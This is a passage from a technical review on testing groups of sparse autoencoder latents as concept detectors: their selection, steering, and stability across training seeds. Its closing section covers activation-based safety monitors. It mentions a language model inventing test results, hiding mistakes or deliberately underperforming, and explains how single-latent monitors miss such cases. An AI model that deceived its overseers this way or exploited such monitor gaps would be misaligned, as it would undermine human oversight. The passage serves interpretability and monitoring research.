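Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. For every latent, the method generates an artificial copy, or knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the method generates them without looking at the labels. A single classifier then learns to predict the label from all the latents and all the copies. If βⱼ is the classifier's weight for latent j and β̃ⱼ is its weight for the copy, the latent's score is

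Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A latent that adds no information about the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents that score −t or less therefore estimates how many useless latents score t or more. The method finds the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the latents that score at least t. On average, the share of false selections is then no more than q.

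Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 latents for the small model Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations reliably takes more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or less.

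The 10% limit is an average over many possible selections, so this set could contain a larger share of errors. The method limits false selections but not misses, so it does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents carry no signal about sentiment. The guarantee is also only approximate here, because it requires copies that match the latents' true distribution. Enkhbayar draws the copies from a normal distribution, but many latents are exactly zero on most texts, and one of the highest-scoring latents fires on only 5% of the sentences.

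Knockoffs are also harder to apply to groups, because they test whether each latent adds information beyond all the others. If two latents are exact duplicates, neither adds anything beyond the other, so the method treats both as useless, even if together they are the best evidence for the concept. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups of latents first and then refining the selection within each group, which would suit a proposed group better. The filter on average activation also needs to change, because it discards rare latents, which are often the ones that cover a concept's unusual cases.

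### Labelled texts from new contexts

Splitting one labelled collection at random into two halves protects against chance fits, but both halves share any gaps in the collection. In the chemistry example, latents A and B catch all 185 chemistry texts that are not about drug synthesis. If the collection contains no texts on drug synthesis, recall is 1.00 in both halves, and the researcher doesn't learn that the group misses that topic.

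A stricter test leaves out an entire kind of case when choosing the group, then measures recall on it. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for broad concepts such as animals and countries, divides its data this way. For concepts with subcategories, it uses ten splits. Five leave out a whole subcategory, such as birds, and five leave out individual members from across the subcategories. Leaving out a subcategory is harder, because a latent for mammals that was chosen using lions can also work for horses but will not help with birds.

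Negative texts, which lack the concept, should also be chosen carefully. If the chemistry texts come from textbooks and the negative texts come from newspapers, a group that responds to textbook style will pass the test. Good negative texts share the setting of the positive ones. For example, texts about drug prices can test a group for chemistry, and texts about hospitals that don't mention doctors can test a group for doctors.

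### Adding adjectives to a noun

Even small changes in wording can change which latents fire. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "yellow" to add latents and leave those for "shovel" active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this expectation. The researchers took 200 nouns and lengthened each phrase one adjective at a time, up to five, using compatible words for properties such as colour, size and condition. They placed every phrase in the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents fired on the noun itself. If F₀ is the set for the bare noun and Fₖ is the set after k adjectives, then

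loss = (number of latents in F₀ but not in Fₖ) / (number of latents in F₀)

The loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. With one adjective, it levelled off at around 50% in deep layers, and further adjectives added at most about 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually had the largest effect. The trends were similar in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

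A TopK SAE cannot avoid such losses, because every new active latent displaces an old one, but other designs can. On artificial activations made by adding independent features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of each feature's latents active when two features occurred together.

Many of the lost latents were detectable in earlier layers. The researchers applied the same SAE to those layers' activations as the model processed the longer phrase. For latents lost in the middle layers of the Gemma models and GPT-2, roughly 50% to 80% had fired in an earlier layer. In Llama, the share was about 40% at every depth. The paper infers that the model still uses much of this information. But earlier activity shows only that an earlier layer carried the information, and an SAE may be unreliable on activations from a layer it wasn't trained on.

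The SAE's responses before its threshold is applied also help show whether lowering the threshold would recover lost latents. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had fired earlier had a response close to zero on the noun. A slightly lower threshold might recover some of them, but with more false alarms. In Mistral, nearly all of these latents had clearly negative responses, so a lower threshold would not help.

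The cause remains unclear. Interference between overlapping latent directions may contribute, because adding random combinations of these directions to an activation caused losses of similar size in some layers, though it did not reproduce the growth with depth. Absorption could also silence a general latent. The researchers doubt that this is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar trends. This is weak evidence, since all the Matryoshka SAEs in the study belong to Gemma 3 models and all the other SAEs belong to different models, so the effect of the SAE design cannot be separated from that of the model.

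The results are also weaker evidence against latent groups than they first appear, because the study tracks every latent active on the noun rather than a group chosen for one concept. Some of those latents may represent that the noun comes straight after "a", or which word is likely to come next, and these should change when the phrase gains an adjective. The large effect of the first adjective fits this explanation, because adding it separates the noun from "a". When half the active latents are lost, a "shovel" group could have kept all its members or lost them all.

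If each active latent had an independent 50% chance of turning off, a detector with one active latent would fail half the time, while a group with five would lose all of them about 3% of the time. Related latents probably turn off together, which would raise the group's failure rate. To settle this, one could fix a group for one concept in advance and measure its recall with zero to five adjectives.

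The same paper gives another reason not to treat the full set of active latents as a concept. It clustered words by how much their active latents overlapped and compared the clusters with human categories such as birds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Llama, the latent-based clusters scored 0.30 at the best layer, compared with 0.43 for clusters based on the raw activations. In the Gemma models the two methods were closer, and latents sometimes did slightly better. Within a category, overlap was almost unrelated to people's judgments of how typical a member is, such as a robin or a penguin among birds.

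### What to compare the group with

To test whether grouping helps, the researcher should compare the group with the best single latent. The researcher should choose both using the same data and score both on the same new texts.

Comparing the proposed group with random groups shows how much of its score comes from size alone. If ten unrelated latents each fire independently on 5% of texts, at least one will fire on about 40% of texts. If any active member counts as a detection, the group will have a recall of about 0.40 for every concept. Random groups should therefore match the proposed group in the number of members and how often each member fires. They should also get as many attempts, so a researcher who tries seven versions of a group and reports the best should compare it with the best of seven random groups.

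Comparing the group with a linear probe trained on the same labels indicates how much of the available information the group misses. If both perform badly, the labels may be inconsistent. A group that performs worse than the probe may still be worth using, because the features that activate can indicate what kind of case the group detected.

### Removing one member at a time

In the chemistry example, the group of A, B and C has an F1 of 0.92. Removing one member gives the following results:

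| Removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (general chemistry) | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B (polymers) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| C (drug synthesis) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Removing feature C raises F1, but the group then misses every drug synthesis case. An average may not show a feature's value if the cases it detects are rare, so the loss from removing it needs to be measured separately for each kind of case.

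If two latents in a group are duplicates, removing either one alone doesn't reduce the group's performance, so a researcher who deletes every member that seems useless will delete both and lose what they contributed. The safe procedure is to remove one, refit any learned weights, and test the remaining members again.

### Swapping one answer for another

Detection tests cannot show whether a group influences the model's output. Birardi and Paulo test this by trying to replace one answer with another. They grouped latents from transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, using each latent's responses to a few short prompts, and named each group, for example "Texas". They then took questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" Each question has groups for the input (Dallas), the intermediate step (Texas) and the answer (Austin).

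Swapping Indiana for Minnesota, for example, means suppressing the groups from a question about an Indiana city and raising the corresponding groups for Minnesota. The swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the first token of "Saint Paul". The test used 2,450 pairs for state capitals and 90 to 132 for each of the other three kinds of question.

They compared the groups with two controls. The first used random latents from outside the relevant groups, with the same number in each layer, because latents in different layers can have very different effects on the output. The second used the latents with the most influence on the original answers, regardless of their labels, up to the same total influence as the group.

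| Question | All groups, fixed strength | All groups, best strength | Best subset and strength | Random latents | Most influential latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 31.5% | 43.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 5.6% | 15.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 23.5% | 25.8% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 3.3% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

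The 72.8% figure is also inflated by selection, because it counts the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair of states, chosen after the outcomes were known. The random control gets the best of only three sets, although both get the same search over strengths. The fairest comparison uses all the groups and adjusts only the strength. The groups still beat both controls on every kind of question in that comparison. For state capitals, the result is 43.1% versus 0.7%, a difference too large for the extra attempts to explain. But a researcher who has to fix the groups in advance should expect a result closer to 43% than to 73%.

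The experiment also tested the effect of leaving out one group. For questions about books, using all three groups at a fixed strength succeeded in 5.6% of swaps. Leaving out the group for the character named in the question raised success to 66.7%. For state capitals, leaving out the city group raised success from 31.5% to 43.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input groups, such as those for the character and the city, encode what the model reads, while the other groups encode what it should produce. A "Dallas" group can detect Dallas very well and still make an intervention less successful.

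The number of latents a group needs seems to vary. When the target answer was the founder of Facebook, raising all 67 latents worked, but raising only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential did not, at any of four strengths. For Dallas, a person had also grouped 22 latents by hand. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the hand-made groups succeeded for 38 states and the automatic ones for 40. Each attempt raised about 4 latents with the hand-made groups and about 97 with the automatic ones, so most of the latents in the automatic groups were unnecessary for this target. With the names of the hand-made groups shuffled, none of the 49 swaps worked.

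### Effects that a real concept should not have

Suppressing the model's original answer is poor evidence that a group represents the proposed concept. In three of the four kinds of question, random latents suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they didn't move the model towards the target answer. Any large disturbance can make a confident answer less likely. To be convincing, an intervention has to produce a specific new answer that we would expect from the group's label.

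The intervention should also leave the rest of the output intact. In a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, intervening at the standard strength produced a fragment of program code, while a quarter of that strength gave the right capital. One way to measure the damage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention. In 30 tests on state capitals, no swap succeeded when the divergence was 12 or higher. The divergence measures disruption only on the question itself, so a full test would also apply the intervention to unrelated prompts.

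A tester needs to read the model's outputs as well as count successes, because a swap can meet the criterion with only a weak effect. In one successful painting swap, the target name "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6%, and the original painter's name "Georges" still dominated. Failures can be equally informative. Raising the Kansas groups made the model name Hutchinson, another city in Kansas, instead of the correct answer, Topeka. Raising the company group for Oculus produced the product name "Rift" instead of the founder. In both cases the groups had a real and fairly specific effect, but their labels misdescribed it.

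### Whether a group covers the whole concept

A swap tests one value at a time. MAxBench tests whether a representation produces the full range of a concept, and nothing else. Its concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For SAEs, Appapogu and colleagues choose up to 16 latents whose firing best matches the concept's labels. They draw random points s from the space that the latents' decoder directions span, and move the model's activation h towards each point:

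h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The model then answers an ordinary request that has nothing to do with the concept. A language model judges whether the concept appears, whether the text is fluent and whether it follows the request. A fourth score, for diversity, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept's members and categories. A group for "animals" that produces only mammals would score well on the concept but poorly on diversity. The final score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of all four, so a low value on any one pulls it down.

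| Source of the steering | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| One direction (difference of averages) | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Random directions around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

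SAE latents did slightly better than one direction on three of the four models, but the differences were small compared with the variation between concepts and data splits. The probe's subspace did better than the latents on every model. For days of the week, the best method on Gemma 3 27B was a curve through the average activation for each day, which scored 1.93, while SAE latents scored 1.31.

This comparison puts the latents at a disadvantage in several ways. Points in the probe's subspace are centred on the average activation for the concept, while points for the SAE are centred on zero. The centre matters a great deal. Removing it lowered the scores of the other subspace methods too, and on Gemma 3 1B even random directions around the right centre beat the SAE. The sampling also gives latents negative strengths as often as positive ones, although an SAE latent can never be negative.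 The selection rule scores each latent separately, so it may choose several near-duplicates over latents that cover different parts of the concept. A better-chosen group, centred in the same way and limited to positive strengths, might score considerably higher. The scores also measure only steering, and a group that steers badly may still detect the concept well.

Other tests of groups could copy a control from Appapogu and colleagues, who also ran their methods on a collection of unrelated nouns, such as "bird", "king" and "train", which should have no shared structure. On Gemma 3 27B, and for some methods on Qwen 3.5 4B, some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns. A high score on those models is therefore evidence of a shared concept only if it clearly exceeds the same method's score on unrelated words.

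## Whether groups reappear when training is repeated

A group can pass every test on the SAE it came from and still depend on that SAE's seed, the random starting point of its training. If a researcher trains a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed, applies the same labels and rule, and gets a group that responds to different texts, then the first group was partly an accident of its training run. Several studies have measured how often single latents reappear, but the evidence on groups is indirect.

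### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their latents.

Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so the latents of two SAEs must be paired before the shared ones can be counted. Paulo and Belrose matched each latent with exactly one latent in the other SAE, choosing the pairs that maximized total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the decoder directions and the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

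The alternative is many-to-one matching, which pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, even if several latents share the same one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used this method, which takes less computation, and found that the choice hardly matters, since the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

The similarities between partners clustered at a high and a low level, so a single threshold separates the two clusters reasonably well. But a threshold of 0.7 is lenient, because two directions with that similarity are 46 degrees apart, and the component of each perpendicular to the other accounts for about half of its squared length.

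On the smaller model Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of their latents. Adding more runs slowly increased the share of latents that had a counterpart in another run. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents fired per token, and it rose with longer training.

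Many unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and an unrelated description. One run can therefore lack a good detector that another run has, and a group that relies on such a latent may miss the cases it detects when training is repeated.

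### Ninety-six SAEs for one layer

Two runs can show only whether a latent reappeared once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the reappearance rate:

p = (number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine similarity of at least 0.7) / 95

The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few latents had a rate near that. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The researchers call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05, meaning it reappeared in at most four of the other 95 SAEs. They also compared several SAE designs on the same layer.

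| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several limits on the number of active latents. The most stable design explains the least variance, but greater stability does not always mean less explained variance. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 and a TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's. The ranking of designs may also depend on the setting. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note that Song and colleagues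 found TopK SAEs more consistent than the standard design, while Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent. Brzozowski and Chung do not try to resolve the conflict, but they report Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that different shares of dead latents may partly explain it.

With more training, the share of unstable latents fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although descriptions of the latents still scored well. Measuring how often latents reappear can therefore reveal a failure that description scores don't show.

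Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%) and tended to respond to spelling. Among reasonably accurate latent descriptions, 39% of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones.

The researchers tested how much unstable latents matter by setting some latents to zero and measuring the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing stable latents still did far more damage to both.

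This is reassuring for a group whose main members are stable. But both measures average over all text, so losing a latent that covers a rare case barely changes them.

### A reproducible subspace with about 500 dimensions

An unstable latent may be missing from another SAE because that SAE divides the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such regions by finding the main directions of all the unstable latents in one SAE, taken as a single set, and measuring how much of another SAE's unstable latents those directions could reconstruct. The directions reconstructed the second SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the first's.

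They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It did about as well on a different SAE as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 of up to 0.73, whereas labelling every latent as unstable would score less than 0.2. Unstable latents therefore come from a recognisable part of the space.

However, the unstable latents occupy a very large part of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was about 0.59 to 0.65 of the 768 dimensions, depending on the cut-off, compared with about 0.8 for equally large sets of stable latents. A random 500-dimensional subspace of this space would contain, on average, 65% of the squared length of any direction.

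The shared subspace combines roughly 1,600 latents per SAE, which respond to things as different as the letters "Tor" and first names. Two SAEs could share this subspace and still have no matching group for any single concept. The result shows that instability has structure, but not that the group for chemistry, or any other concept, reappears.

The researchers tested the proposed mechanism on a smaller scale with synthetic data. They made 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane, which gave that part of the dictionary rank 2. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost every time. The latents for the features in the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than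 expected by chance.

The experiment shows that features crowded into few dimensions can be hard to recover individually. But different choices of direction within the plane cannot fully explain the rate of 0.25. If every SAE had 20 latents spread at random over the plane, a latent would have a counterpart within 46 degrees more than 99% of the time. The lower rate implies that many of these latents point partly out of the plane, or that the SAEs put few latents in it.

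*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that for linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity, all solutions with the lowest loss on the same data share a subspace, but the coordinates within it depend on the starting point. Sparsity usually removes much of this freedom, because most rotated dictionaries would need more active latents. The synthetic experiment suggests that sparsity removes less of it where many features share a few dimensions.

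### Latents with close neighbours are more stable

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours were more stable than those with few. They had expected the opposite, on the reasoning that crowding makes features hard to recover.

One study trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each on Pythia-70M. A latent was stable if it had a match at a threshold of 0.7 in both other SAEs and unstable if it had one in neither. The study measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, meaning that a randomly chosen stable latent had closer neighbours than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time (chance is 50%). Firing frequency alone reached 0.610, and six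 such statistics together reached 0.869.

Lim and colleagues consider two explanations for the matches in crowded regions. These regions may contain concepts so important to the model that every training run produces many latents for them. Alternatively, the matches may be accidental. In a crowded region that every SAE covers, another SAE will probably have some direction within 46 degrees of any given latent, whether or not the two respond to the same thing.

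The evidence suggests that the matches are not accidental. Stable latents and their counterparts fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best counterpart had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest (0.95) in the most crowded tenth of latents and lowest (0.87) in the most isolated tenth, the reverse of what accidental matches would produce. When the researchers randomly rotated one dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted matches no better than chance.

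The link between crowding and stability supports the importance explanation but doesn't establish it, because nobody measured how important the crowded regions are to the model. A latent's contribution to reconstruction predicted stability at 0.802, almost as well as crowding did, which is consistent with that explanation. But crowded latents might also be distinct values of one concept. Latents for the seven weekdays, for example, could be close together because they share a "day" component, and stable because the data contain the same seven clusters in every run.

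The result is compatible with the large shared subspace, because a set of latents can use fewer dimensions without pointing in similar directions. If 1,600 directions are spread at random over 500 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

The finding is mildly encouraging for groups whose members have similar directions, because each member is more likely than average to reappear. The evidence is weaker for groups that include absorbing children, whose directions may differ greatly from the rest of the group. All the runs also used the training data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

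### Replacing one latent with several

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) comes closer to testing groups. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer of an image model and recorded the change in the model's output, then did the same with the latent's partner from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

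In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Similar directions were not enough. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. A formula for the error at the edited layer helps to explain this:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the activations, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. If the sizes are equal and both similarities are 0.9, the error is 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25 for a pass.

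Li also replaced the single partner with several latents. One version chose up to eight latents from the other SAE, and another fitted a weighted sum of all of them. The table shows how many of the 2,560 latent pairs in each setting passed.

| Replacement | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single partner | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
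| Weighted sum of all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

These replacements fixed very few of the failures. They should have fixed many if the main difference between seeds were that one latent in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second, so this simple kind of splitting explains little of the seed dependence in these SAEs.

But this experiment tests whether several latents can reproduce one latent, not whether they can reproduce a group. Suppose one SAE divides chemistry into organic and inorganic, while another divides it into laboratory and industrial. No combination of the laboratory and industrial latents can reproduce the organic latent, because neither distinguishes organic from inorganic texts. Yet each pair covers all of chemistry, so the two groups may be equivalent even though no latent in one can be reproduced from the latents in the other.

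### How much of one group another group carries

The optimal-transport comparison of Suvorikova and colleagues can measure whether a group reappears when training is repeated. The measure is θ(I, J), the fraction of group I's weight (its share of squared activation) that the transport plan assigns to group J.

As with splits between dictionary sizes, a narrow latent's activation similarity to the original latent is the square root of its share of the original's squared activation. Suppose a chemistry latent in one SAE corresponds to three latents in another, which carry 50%, 30% and 20% of its squared activation. Their similarities to it are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A search for single counterparts with a similarity of at least 0.75 would miss all three, and the chemistry latent would seem to have disappeared, even though the three together account for all of its squared activation.

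The method can also match groups whose latents have no close individual matches. Suppose one SAE splits chemistry into organic and inorganic latents, and another splits it into laboratory and industrial latents. If organic and inorganic texts each carry half of the chemistry activation, and each half divides equally between laboratory and industrial texts, then every latent has a similarity of 0.5 to both latents in the other SAE, but θ between the two groups is 100%.

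The fraction θ can differ a great deal between the two directions. In SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents from different seeds that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but that was only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, because the second latent also carries activity that the first SAE assigns to other latents. A comparison of groups should therefore report θ in both directions.

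A high θ also needs checking, because the plan must assign all the weight even if nothing in the other dictionary is similar. One safeguard is to count only weight that goes to latents above a similarity threshold, but in the 50/30/20 split the threshold would have to be as low as 0.45 to include the third latent. Comparing θ with its value for random groups of the same total weight is probably more useful. The text also matters. When the researchers compared stories about animals with stories about families, they rejected the hypothesis that the fractions were equal in 91 of 120 tests.

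Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with different seeds on GPT-2 and two other small models, and found that the differences were concentrated in weak or rare latents. The latents that supplied the last 10% of the squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the total difference between dictionaries. This is a concern for groups that rely on narrow members to catch unusual cases. The study did not group latents around labelled concepts, so its results don't show whether such groups reappear with a different seed.

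### A direct test of group stability

A direct test would repeat the entire procedure that produced the group. A researcher would train perhaps five or more SAEs, each with different starting weights and a different order of training data. For each SAE, the researcher would choose a group using the same labelled texts, membership rule and combination rule, without looking at the groups from the other SAEs. The researcher would then compare the groups on new labelled texts in four ways.

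| What to compare | Measure |
|---|---|
| Combined activations | Correlation between the groups' results, calculated separately for texts with and without the concept |
| Spans | Average share of the squared length of one group's span that lies within the other's |
| Errors | Share of the texts missed by one group that the other also misses |
| Weight | θ in both directions |

Combined activations need a separate calculation because two groups that both track the same labels will mostly agree for that reason alone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts are about chemistry, and that two groups each catch 160 of them with no false alarms. Even if their misses are independent, the groups give the same answer on 936 texts. The test should therefore check whether they also agree on which chemistry texts activate them strongly, weakly or not at all.

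The span comparison is much more informative for small groups than for the pooled unstable latents. Two random five-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions overlap by 0.65% on average, compared with 65% for two random 500-dimensional subspaces. A 20% overlap between two small groups would therefore be strong evidence of a common direction. A low overlap would be harder to interpret, because members that respond to the same texts can have different directions.

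Comparing the texts that each group misses shows whether training with another seed could help. If the two groups miss mostly different texts, combining them raises recall from 0.80 to 0.96 in the example above. If they miss the same 40 texts, the cause is probably the labels, the language model or the SAE design, and more seeds will not fix it.

Every measure needs matched random groups and the best single latents as baselines, just as a test within one SAE does. If the best single latents agree across the two SAEs as well as the groups do, grouping has not made the detector more reproducible. The strongest evidence for groups would be close agreement between their combined activations even though many members have no individual counterpart in the other SAE.

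No published study appears to have tested whether the same groups reappear when an SAE is retrained. Barez and colleagues suggest that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than single latents, which is plausible but needs evidence. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* finds that its groups for grammatical categories usually stay active on at least 95% of suitable tokens in new text. This shows that the groups are stable across data within one SAE, but they might differ in another.

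The closest result for whole groups concerns vocabulary tokens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trains SAEs on the vectors that Qwen3.5-2B uses to score possible next tokens, and each SAE yields a group of tokens related to a chosen one. Where two runs agreed on a token, a held-out run recovered it about 75% of the time, compared with about half for a simpler nearest-neighbour method and 1% for groups from unrelated comparisons. The complete groups still varied between runs. Groups of latents may likewise have some members that recur across runs and others that change, but the comparison is loose because tokens have a fixed identity in every run and latents do not.

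### Ways to make dictionaries more stable

The simplest ways to raise agreement between seeds are to train for longer, use a smaller dictionary or allow fewer active latents. Longer training takes more computing, and the other two lose detail. Another option is to penalise the squared size of the SAE's weights, as Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Among latents that stayed alive, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

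The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from this smaller effective size. The lost latents may be the narrow ones that cover a group's unusual cases. Stability was also very low to begin with. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable in the same layer of the same model after a billion training tokens, although they used a smaller dictionary and a looser criterion.

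With the penalty, steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. But this includes only latents with a valid automatic description, and 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Counting those as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

Pooling directions from several SAEs keeps more of the reconstruction quality. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the SAEs' decoder directions, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and scored slightly better on single-latent probing (0.673 versus 0.656), but slightly worse on two concept-removal tests. A modest number of source SAEs was enough, though training several multiplies the compute needed.

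Pooling has two drawbacks for groups. Selecting directions by how often they reappear discards rare latents that only some runs find, even if those latents detect real cases. Pooling also treats any two directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as duplicates, even when both come from the same SAE. It could therefore merge latents for neighbouring weekdays, which may be that similar even though they respond to different days.

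Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of representative data points. They appeared much more stable than ordinary SAEs, but Brzozowski and Chung found that this was because every run started from the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave the runs different starting points on Pythia-160M, the restriction made the runs converge more slowly: after 50 million tokens, the average distance between dictionaries had fallen to about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

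The researchers also found that the usual measure, cosine similarity, can overstate how alike directions are. If activations lie far from the origin, directions towards different data points look similar because they all share the average activation. Among the representative points for Pythia, the mean cosine similarity fell from 0.36 to 0.002 when the researchers subtracted this average. Any test of group stability should therefore subtract it too.

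*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, which searches for the best sparse set of activations given the current dictionary. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for activations than the average of six SAE designs. But each new input requires many steps of calculation instead of one pass through an encoder, which matters if a monitor has to process every token.

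In their artificial data, dictionaries that agreed across seeds also tended to recover the true features, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. But those features occurred independently, so the data contained no parent and child features. The method still uses an L1 penalty to choose which latents are active, which favours absorption. Every seed could therefore learn the same absorbing code, in which the parent latent misses the same cases.

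## Monitoring safety-relevant concepts with groups of latents

A general latent that misses the same cases in every training run is a particular problem for a safety monitor. Such a monitor reads a language model's activations while the model works, computes a score from them, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A person may then review the transcript of the conversation or task, or the system may block the model's next action. Monitoring activations is useful because they may contain information that the model's text leaves out. For example, a model can report an invented test result confidently even if it represents the result as false.

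The simplest monitor, a single latent labelled "deception", may miss some cases because deception takes many forms, such as inventing a result, leaving out an inconvenient fact, covering up a mistake or deliberately doing badly on a test. A separate latent for invented results may absorb the general "deception" direction, so that the general latent does not activate on those cases. Rarer forms may have no latent at all.

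Adding the specific latents to the group catches some of the cases it would otherwise miss, but each one also adds false alarms. These add up quickly when nearly all transcripts are harmless.

### Twenty latents and 100,000 transcripts

Suppose that a monitor covers 100,000 transcripts, 10 of them harmful. One latent with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches 7 of the 10 and raises about 100 false alarms. Twenty latents joined by the rule "any member fires" might reach a recall of 95%. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, the group's false-alarm rate is

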